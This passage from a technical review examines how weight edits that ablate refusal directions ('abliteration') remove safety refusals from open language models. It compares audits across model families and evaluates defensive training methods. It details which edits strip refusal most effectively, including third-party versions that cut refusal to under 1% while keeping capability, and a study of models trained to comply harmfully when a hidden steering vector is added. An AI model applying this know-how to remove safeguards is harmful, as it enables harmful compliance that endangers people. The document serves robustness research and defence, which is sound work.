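| Olmo 3.1 32B | Output | 64 | 84.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Input | 64 | 76.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Input | 64 | 89.9% | 74.3% |
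| Mistral Small, 2024 | Input | 56 | 55.7% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Input | 40 | 73.6% | 28.5% |

The models with output norms kept between 33.5% and 90.1% refusal, and those with only input norms kept between 28.5% and 74.3%. The ranges overlap so much that norm placement alone does not predict which models keep more refusal. OLMo 2 kept less refusal than either Qwen model, while Qwen3.8 kept more than either OLMo model and about as much as Gemma 2.

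The two groups also overlap when remaining refusal is measured as a share of each model's original refusal rate. That share was 40% to 101% in the models with output norms and 39% to 83% in the others.

The number of layers does no better. Four of the models have 64 layers, and their remaining refusal ranges from 33.5% to 74.3%.

The models with output norms kept more refusal on average, 66% against 46%. The leak through unequal output gains predicts a difference in this direction, since it makes a weight edit incomplete in these models. But the average depends heavily on Gemma 4, where no version of the plain edit within the permitted limit had any real effect. Refusal fell only in versions that changed the model's predictions drastically. The more flexible edit left 0.6% refusal in the same model, so the 90.1% left by the plain edit reflects a failure of that edit more than a robust model.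 Young did not establish why the plain edit failed.

### The two OLMo models

The OLMo pair comes closest to a natural experiment because both models have 64 layers and only output norms, and they refused almost equally often before any edit. If norm placement and depth determined how easily edits remove refusal, the same edits should have left similar amounts of refusal in both models.

All three direction-based edits left more refusal in the newer model than in the older one. The difference was 34.8 percentage points for the plain edit and 61.4 and 14.4 points for the other two. The average difference was 36.9 points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 52 after allowing for variation between runs. That is larger than the 20-point average difference between the two norm placements.

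The result held separately on the public prompts and the malicious-code prompts, though the gap was much smaller on the code prompts (4.8 points, compared with 45.2 on the public prompts). When a second language model judged the same answers, the average difference was 32.3 points.

The flexible edit left a refusal rate of 13.3% in OLMo 2 and 10.8% in Olmo 3.1, so the newer model is harder to edit only when the edit removes refusal directions. This would fit a model that spreads refusal over more directions, but Young did not measure how many directions refusal occupies in either model.

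The comparison is weaker because the two models differ in architecture, training data and how their developers taught them to refuse. In Olmo 3.1, three out of every four layers restrict attention to a limited window of recent tokens. Young suggests one possible cause in the training, more varied wording at the start of refusals, but did not test it on this pair.

Second, the edits had unequal side effects. Young measured how much less probable the original model's harmless answers became after each edit. The plain edit lowered log-probability per token by an average of 0.051 in OLMo 2 but only 0.008 in Olmo 3.1, although it changed first-token predictions by almost the same amount in both. The edit to Olmo 3.1 was therefore much milder when measured over whole answers, which may explain some of that model's apparent robustness.

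Third, under the plain edit, the two models differed less in harmful answers than in refusals. A separate HarmBench classifier labelled 32.0% of the edited OLMo 2's answers as harmful and 20.4% of the edited Olmo 3.1's, a gap of 11.6 points, compared with 34.8 points for refusals. It labelled less than half of the edited OLMo 2's non-refusals as harmful. For the edit with the largest gap in refusals, however, the gap in harmful answers was just as large, at 61.9 points.

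The other pairs also give little support to depth as the main explanation:

| Pair | Layers, older and newer | Change in refusal before editing | Average change in refusal left by direction-based edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 64, 64 | +0.8 points | +36.9 points |
| Qwen | 64, 64 | +13.1 points | +10.7 points |
| Gemma | 46, 60 | +1.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Mistral Small | 56, 40 | +17.9 points | −1.2 points |

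The largest changes occurred in the two pairs whose depth stayed the same. The newer Mistral Small has 16 fewer layers than the older one, yet the edits left almost the same amount of refusal in both. One could still read this as evidence that depth helps preserve refusal, because the newer model refused more before the edits and therefore lost more. The newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on requests for malicious code but 6.8 points less on the public prompts.

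### Correcting for the output gains

The OLMo models place their norms in the same positions but have different learned gains. This could explain the difference between the models if the newer one's gains let more of the removed direction back into the residual stream. Young tested this with a control that adjusts one of the refined edits for the output gains, so that the direction should also be absent after the norm.

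| Model | Refusal without the correction | Refusal with it | Change in average capability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.2% | 41.0% | Not significant on any test |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.4% | 20.5% | −21.4 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.6% | 0.5% | −8.1 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 65.0% | 57.5% | Not significant on any test |

The correction lowered refusal by a further 3 to 20 points in all four models, which is evidence that the leak matters in practice. The largest reduction, in Gemma 4, is the hardest to interpret because the corrected edit also lowered the model's score by 53 points on a programming test and by 21.4 points on average over five tests, whereas the uncorrected edit had lowered it by about half a point. An edit that does this much damage may reduce refusal for reasons unrelated to the leak. The same concern applies to OLMo 2, though its losses were smaller.

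For this edit, correcting for the leak shrank the gap between the OLMo models only from 61.4 to 57.0 points. If the correction worked as intended, the leak accounts for at most about 7% of the gap and cannot be the main cause. OLMo 2 had only 3.6% refusal left to lose, so the comparison in points understates the correction's effect on that model. The 57.5% refusal that remained in Olmo 3.1 after the correction is more informative than the change in the gap.

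Young applied the control to only one of the three direction-based edits, so there is no corrected figure for the plain edit's 34.8-point gap. Young also checked the correction only on the weights, not in running models.

Learned gains could still matter in ways the correction does not address. An output norm can still enlarge the part of a write that remains after an edit. The gains also help shape what the model learns to write during training, including how it divides refusal among different directions, and a correction made after training cannot undo that.

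Young also read the gains from the released weights, which partly answers the earlier question of how unequal they are. The usual measure is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In a typical Gemma norm, this was 0.65 to 0.68 after attention and 0.38 to 0.62 after the MLP, while in the OLMo models it ranged from 0.09 to 0.34. Gains more than 20 times the median of their layer appeared in 39 of the 92 output norms in Gemma 2 and 27 of the 120 in Gemma 4, but in only 3 of the 128 in one OLMo model and 1 of the 128 in the other.

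The average spread of the gains does not predict how much the correction helps. The two Gemma models have similar spreads after attention, yet the correction lowered their refusal by 4.2 and 19.9 points. It also helped Gemma 2 less than Olmo 3.1, whose gains are far more even. This agrees with the algebra of the leak, where gains matter only in coordinates where r is large. Young did not report the spread weighted toward those coordinates, so the most relevant measurement for the gain hypothesis is still missing.

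### Variation between runs and limits of the search

Young ran the search once for each combination of main model and edit. To measure how much the results varied by chance, Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed. The refusal rate changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The estimated standard deviation of a single result is 9.2 points, so the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 13 points.

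By this standard, the plain edit's 4.3-point difference between the Mistral models is indistinguishable from noise, and the 16.4-point difference between the Gemma models could also be chance. The 34.8-point difference between the OLMo models is well outside that range. The estimate assumes that large models vary as much between runs as small ones, and that this variation is the same at every refusal rate. If results vary more near 50% and less near 0% or 100%, only one of the 16 differences between older and newer main models clearly exceeds the noise, a 61.4-point difference in OLMo.

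The refusal that remains after the audit's edits can also be reduced further. Young tested eight third-party edited versions of the same models, and four of them refused less than any version selected in the audit. One of these, a version of Olmo 3.1, refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for the search's best result, and its average capability changed by less than a point. A high refusal rate in the audit therefore means only that the search found no better edit within its limits. A longer search or a different limit could change how the models rank.

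### How reliable are the judges?

No human checked the answers in Young's audit, so every rate depends on an automatic judge. The simplest method, searching for stock phrases, worked much worse on edited models than on the originals. Its agreement with WildGuard, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 on the original models and 0.40 on the edited main models.

Much of the disagreement between the phrase search and WildGuard depended on how much of each answer the phrase search covered. On the first 100 tokens, their average refusal rates were almost the same, but they differed by 7 points in either direction for a typical edited model. On full answers, the phrase search's refusal rate was 8.4 points higher on average. Most of the extra refusals contained words such as "illegal" or "harmful" but no statement of refusal. An edited model that complies and adds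 a warning can therefore look safer than it is.

Two language-model judges agreed with each other much more closely (kappa 0.82 on edited models), but judges with similar training can make the same mistakes. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which phrase matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and language models trained specifically as judges about 0.81. That comparison did not include edited models, whose answers may be unlike anything the judges saw in training.

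WildGuard and OLMo come from the same developer, and the training data for both OLMo releases include about 50,000 prompts from the data set behind WildGuard. Any shared patterns could affect both WildGuard's judgements and the models' refusals. Most of the gap remained with the second judge, which came from a different developer, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the result.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) applies similar edits to 20 original and edited systems and compares its refusal judges with human labels on a subset of questions. The subset has only five harmful and five harmless questions, so one wrong label on a harmful question changes a system's refusal rate by 20 points. The comparison can expose a very poor judge, but it cannot validate differences of 5 or 10 points between models.

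Even a perfect refusal judge would not measure whether a model complied with a request. Among the edited main models' answers that WildGuard did not call refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled 75% as harmful and WildGuard labelled 56%. The 512-token limit also cut off about two-thirds of the non-refusals, so the judges often received only the beginning of an answer.

### A comparison of 24 models

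A larger sample might separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Young cites a larger study, *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, in which Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied a weight edit to 24 open models with 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. They concluded that the type of safety training and the architecture, not model size, were the most reliable predictors of how much refusal a model lost.

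In this study, "architecture" refers only to the distinction between dense models, which use the same MLP for every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few MLPs from a larger set. The analysis does not cover norm placement, norm gains, residual multipliers or depth.

The evidence for even this distinction is weak. Hadetskyi and colleagues sorted the models into three classes of susceptibility, and their list gives the following counts:

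| Type of model | High | Partial | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixture of experts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The study classed 53% of the dense models and 44% of the mixture-of-experts models as highly susceptible, and 20% and 22% as resistant. Reclassifying a single model would remove most of the difference in high susceptibility. The study also reports a higher median loss of refusal for dense models, but the two groups overlap considerably.

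Safety training looks like a stronger predictor, but the study cannot separate its effect from the developer's. Hadetskyi and colleagues compared the models by training method, architecture and family separately, and did not hold one constant while varying another. Seven of the eight training labels in their list each apply to only one developer's models. For example, all the models labelled GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, are Qwen3 models from Alibaba. A low average for GRPO could come from the method, from Alibaba's data, or from anything else the Qwen3 models share.

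Results also vary widely among models with the same training label. The study describes GRPO models as losing a consistent 5 to 8 points, yet it reports losses of 38.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Both models are dense and share that label, so neither of the study's two best predictors can explain the difference.

The Gemma 3 models, which have output norms as Young's account of the gains indicates, provide some indirect evidence on norms. The smallest lost about 48 points of refusal, among the largest losses in the study, and the 27-billion-parameter version lost about 13. Output norms evidently do not guarantee that a model keeps its refusals, and losses can differ by about 35 points between models with the same norm placement.

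The two audits also reached different results for Mistral models. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that their 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model lost less than 1 point and called it fully resistant. Young's plain edit cut refusal in Mistral Small 3.2, a closely related release of the same size, from 73.6% to 28.5%.

The edits had different aims, which may explain the disagreement. Hadetskyi and colleagues estimated their direction from cybersecurity prompts and wanted to leave other refusals intact, whereas Young used a broad range of harmful prompts. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other edits can remove refusal from models they class as resistant. They also relied on phrase matching to measure refusal, which has the weaknesses that Young found. A model's place in such a ranking therefore depends as much on the edit and the scoring as on the model.

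### Why a few families cannot separate the causes

Young's eight main models come from only four families, each from a different developer. None of the developers changed norm placement between its two releases in the audit, and models from the same developer also tend to share training methods and data sources, so the two releases are not independent tests of any of these factors. Any effect of norm placement is therefore confounded with the other differences between developers' models.

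After the plain edit, the remaining refusal, averaged over each pair, was about 82% in Gemma, 51% in OLMo, 61% in Qwen and 31% in Mistral. If output norms add 20 points in Gemma and OLMo, training and other differences would have to produce 62% in Gemma, 31% in OLMo and the full averages in Qwen and Mistral. If output norms add nothing, those other differences would produce all four averages. Both accounts fit the results perfectly, and the audit contains no data that could distinguish them.

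More runs would not settle whether norm placement has an effect, because the main uncertainty comes from having only two model families in each placement group. Individual results have a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs, which gives the 20-point difference between the groups a standard error of about 6.5 points. If this were the only source of error, the data would show a clear effect of output norms. But if placement had no effect and the four families fell in random order, the two output-norm families would still take the top two places one time in six. In these data they do not, because Qwen, which is in the other group, ranks above OLMo.

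The grouping also combines Gemma's and OLMo's designs, which differ. Separating them would give three designs across four families, leaving two designs with only one family each. An effect of Gemma's design would then be indistinguishable from an effect of other characteristics of the Gemma family.

Adding more architectural variables makes overfitting worse. A model of the four family averages that includes a baseline, norm placement, depth and the spread of gains has four adjustable numbers. Unless two of the variables coincide exactly, it will fit any four averages perfectly, even random ones, leaving no data to test it.

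Reasoning training is another difference between older and newer releases. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that directional ablation increased harmful compliance in four models trained to reason before answering, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. Two of the four were made by further training Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen2.5 model, so their architectures had not changed. The comparison with ordinary chat models relies on an earlier study, not on a matched test of the same models before and after reasoning training. Young switched reasoning off where a model offered it, which makes the answers easier to compare but doesn't remove the effects of the training.

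Auditing more model families would help, particularly families in which only some releases use output norms. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 have output norms, unlike their predecessors. Comparing releases within each family would hold the developer constant, but they would still come from different training runs, with different data and safety training as well as different norms.

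## Changing the training while the architecture stays fixed

Several groups have separated the effects of training from those of architecture by training a model further and comparing how the same kind of edit affects it before and after. Norm placement, the residual multiplier and the number of layers stay the same, so any change in fragility must come from the learned weights.

### Refusal training with the direction removed

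In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three chat models to refuse harmful requests while part of their usual signal for refusing was missing. About half the time, they subtracted the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests from the residual stream, so the model had to base its refusal on something else. They recomputed this difference every few training steps because it changes with the weights.

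In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed one direction before training, kept it fixed, and ablated it at random layers and tokens. They also trained the models to refuse after the opening words of a harmful answer.

The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers under directional ablation. The models in the fourth column received the same extra training without any ablation.

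| Study | Model | Original | Extra training without ablation | Extra training with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
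| Xie and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

Extra refusal training alone lowered the rate by 1.5 to 48.6 percentage points. Removing the direction during training lowered it by a further 25 to 78 points. After this training, the edit made little difference to Yu and colleagues' Llama 3, which answered 7.6% of requests harmfully without the edit and 10.4% with it.

The same recipe worked far better in Llama 3 than in Llama 2. Both models have 32 layers and only input norms, so neither depth nor norm placement explains the 37-point difference.

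The two studies' results for the original models also conflict. Gemma is much more fragile than Llama 3 in one study and less fragile in the other, although both used the same released models. The test prompts differed, and so did the edits, slightly, because Yu and colleagues set the component along r to its average on harmless prompts instead of zero. If such choices can reverse the order of two models, a ranking from a single study is weak evidence about architecture.

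In Xie and colleagues' experiments, fragility changed abruptly with p, the probability that controls how often they ablated the direction during training. Under ablation, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 73.5% of requests after training at p = 0.3, but to 3.3% after training at p = 0.5. (Their main experiment gives 0.2% at p = 0.5, so single results can vary by a few points.) Wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 23.5% at p = 0.3 to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1.

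The training also made the models worse in other ways. In Xie and colleagues' Llama 3, the GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 72.4, and a rating of conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Yu and colleagues recorded smaller losses. MMLU changed by less than a point in all three models, but Mistral complied with 88.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92.4%.

It is unclear how well the first method replicates. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests in Llama 3. Training defences also do not stop every edit. Young cites success rates of 79 to 98% against defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites rates of 49 to 68% against a defence trained on simulated ablation.

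### Changing how refusals are worded

Most refusals are short and begin in the same few ways. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 5,711 ordinary answers and 4,289 longer refusals, which describe the topic neutrally before declining and explaining why. They then applied a weight edit to the original and retrained models.

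| Model | Layers | Refusal after the edit, original model | Refusal after the edit, retrained model | Coherent answers after the edit, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |

Before the edit, all six models refused at least 93% of the harmful requests. Retraining changed the refusal rate after the edit by 72 to 83 percentage points, while the three retrained models differed from one another by only 6. The deeper models refused slightly less often after the edit, but the rates of three models would consistently rise or fall with depth by chance a third of the time.

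Retraining lowered MMLU scores by about a point and made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The edit also damaged the retrained models more than the originals. It raised the perplexity of the smaller retrained Qwen model from 26.7 to 49.5 but hardly changed that of the original version. If the definition of fragility takes lost abilities into account, this extra damage makes the retrained models count as even more robust.

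The experiment includes no model trained on the same requests with short refusals, so some of the gain could come from extra safety training instead of the new wording. The judge labelled answers as safe or unsafe and counted safe ones as refusals, so a model that gave the neutral description and then stopped could be counted as refusing. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested only one type of edit.

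Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a mathematical reason why wording could matter. Suppose a training example has a refusal that begins with token t. The gradient of the loss on that token, with respect to the final activation that the model converts into scores, is

gradient = Wp − w_t

where p is the model's predicted distribution over tokens, w_t is the output vector for token t, and the columns of W are the output vectors for all tokens. If every refusal begins with the same token, every example contributes the same −w_t, so training moves the activations for all harmful prompts in much the same direction.

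Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is roughly the number of dominant directions in the matrix. For the matrix that records the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token. It is 1 if all refusals begin with "I", about 1.4 if 70% of them do, and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens.

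It is harder to show that this variety reaches earlier layers. Labunets proves that one layer can change the stable rank of the gradients by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the most the layer stretches any direction to the least. With κ = 2, eight layers could change it by a factor of up to 65,536, so the guarantee is useless for a deep model. In measurements on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, however, the changes stayed within a limited range.

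When Labunets fine-tuned this model on synthetic refusals, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank and less effective ablation. This supports Young's suggestion that varied openings could explain why the newer of two large OLMo models kept more refusal. However, the result comes from one small model, and robustness need not come from extra dimensions. Young cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions.

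### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also change a model's safety data before fine-tuning. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compares six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One version learned from an unfiltered mixture and another only from text that classifiers rated safe. The other four also learned from unsafe text that the developers rewrote as educational or cautionary material. Of these four, one had training data that also included tags marking harmful content, one had example refusals, and one had both.

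The version with all the ingredients had the smallest drop in refusals under ablation. The version with rewritten text but no tags or refusals had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterward. A high refusal rate before ablation therefore did not predict robustness.

The evidence for any particular ingredient is weak. Each rate comes from 50 harmful prompts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The study concludes that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the six versions was trained on refusals alone. The names of the released checkpoints also suggest that the full recipe used a later version of the fine-tuning data.

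A more basic problem is that the edit may not have ablated the refusal direction. The researchers say they centred the activations within each group of prompts before finding the main direction of variation, which removes the difference between the two group means. A model could then keep its refusals because the edit missed that direction, and this might explain why a Qwen3 model in the same study lost none. The study tested no other edit and measured no loss of capability beyond refusals of harmless prompts.

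### Models that behave alike but differ in fragility

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, used training to make three chat models more fragile. They trained each model to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use, but to comply when a particular small vector was added to the residual stream. The vector's relative strength was 0.06, which turns the stream by about 3 degrees if the two are at right angles. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after this training.

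| Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| The vector used in training | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| A vector of similar size, optimized for each prompt | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| A random vector of similar size | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |

Ordinary safety tests did not consistently distinguish the retrained models from the originals. Neither did a classifier that Jiang and colleagues had trained to recognize harmful answers from the original models' activations. But when the training vector was applied at the same relative strength, the retrained models' rates of harmful answers were 71 to 96 points higher than the originals'. The three originals differed from one another by at most 17 points. Gemma 2, the only one of the three with output norms, had the lowest rate before retraining and the highest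 after. The rates for the training vector come from only 24 prompts.

The models differed in how close they were to complying. Jiang and colleagues measured the residual stream's position along the direction from the original model (0) to an openly harmful version (1). In the middle layers of the retrained models, this position was 0.98 or 0.99 on prompts that the models went on to refuse. Later layers brought it back to between 0.10 and 0.41. This fits the idea of a threshold, since two models can refuse the same prompt at very different distances from the boundary.

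Jiang and colleagues tested whether the activations alone caused the fragility by copying them from each retrained model into its original, whose own later layers then processed them. The original models gave harmful answers to 17% of prompts for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when the researchers copied in the original models' own activations. Much of the fragility therefore came from the activations, although changes to later layers probably contributed, especially in Gemma.

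These models show what training can do, but they don't establish its usual effect. Jiang and colleagues tested four released safety-trained models, and only Qwen2.5 7B clearly responded more to its refusal direction than to a random one. On 60 prompts, it gave 16 harmful answers with the refusal direction and 8 with the random one.

They also warn against comparing their vulnerability score across architectures. Apart from a tiny constant, the score is

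score = (drop in harmlessness) / log(1 + ‖δ‖)

where δ is the added vector and an automatic model rates harmlessness. At the embedding layer, where the stream contains only the tokens' starting vectors, the retrained models scored up to 25.4 in Llama but less than 1 in Gemma. Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap to the scale of the embeddings, not to vulnerability.

The formula can produce this result because the size of δ is set as a fraction of the activations, so larger embeddings receive a longer vector. If the same drop in harmlessness takes a vector of length 0.1 in one model and 10 in another, the first model's score is 25 times as high, even if the relative strengths are equal. Comparing a retrained model with the original largely avoids this problem. At the layer where the training vector had been applied, the retrained models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals.

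### Did the norm gains change?

Together, these experiments show that training can change fragility by tens of points while norm placement, the residual multiplier and depth stay fixed. They do not show that architecture is irrelevant, because fine-tuning may change the norm gains and the architecture may limit what a given kind of training can achieve.

Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's matrices. The gains are not part of those matrices, so they probably stayed fixed, although neither group states this. Abu Shairah and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they trained the gains. Each SmolLM2 version has its own learned gains. None of the five papers reports measurements of the gains.

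If the gains did stay fixed in Xie and colleagues' Llama 3, harmful answers under ablation fell by 92 points without any change in g. But an adapter can have the same effect as a larger gain. After an input norm, a sublayer's matrix W computes WGx / RMS(x), where G has the gains on its diagonal. If none of the gains is zero, adding the matrix

WGr rᵀG⁻¹

to W doubles the sublayer's response to the component along r and leaves its response to everything at right angles unchanged. This matrix has rank one, so even the smallest adapter could learn it, and a comparison of g before and after training would miss the change.

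Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, state that they froze all the original weights. They trained adapters on the matrices that write to the residual stream, to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along r. They measured separation as the squared difference between the two means along r, divided by the sum of the variances. Rescaling the activations multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so a model cannot reduce the measure by rescaling alone.

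### Matched architectures with the same safety training

The converse experiment would be to train models that differ only in norm placement, residual multiplier or depth, give them the same safety training and apply the same edits. None of the works cited here does this. Kim and colleagues trained matched models with different norm placements, and Dey and colleagues varied the residual multiplier and depth, but both groups studied how well the models trained and did not study refusal.

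Brugere and colleagues come closest to testing whether norm placement changes how well a defence works. They applied seven defences, most of them training methods, to eight released chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated both the defences and the edits with three random seeds. The models cover all three current norm placements, with two OLMo 2 models, one Gemma 2 model and several with input norms only. Their own defence had the best average score across the eight models, but an average cannot show whether the defence's effect depends on norm placement. Comparing individual models would not isolate norm placement either, because they also differ in their pretraining and original safety training.

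A smaller comparison has the same limitation. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) rewrote weights directly, without training, to disguise the refusal direction while preserving normal behaviour. This increased the refusal left after a later weight edit by 2.2 points in Llama 3 8B and 14.7 points in Gemma 2 9B, but Gemma lost more general ability. Gemma has output norms and Llama does not, but one model of each kind cannot show that the norms caused the difference.

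There is a reason to expect some interaction between norms and training. Suppose a matrix's output has length 10 and lies at right angles to r, and an adapter adds a component of length v along r. Without an output norm, the write has a component of v along r, which can grow without limit. With an output norm whose equal, frozen gains fix the length of every write at 10, the component is

10v / √(100 + v²)

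This is 7.1 when v = 10 and can never exceed 10. To strengthen refusal further, training would have to change the writes of more sublayers. Two models with different norms could therefore learn different forms of refusal from the same safety data. A matched experiment would include this effect in its measure of fragility.

Pretraining the matched models would take most of the compute, since Xie and colleagues needed only about 45 minutes on one graphics processor to safety-train each model. Each design would also need several runs, because Young's results varied so much from one run to the next.
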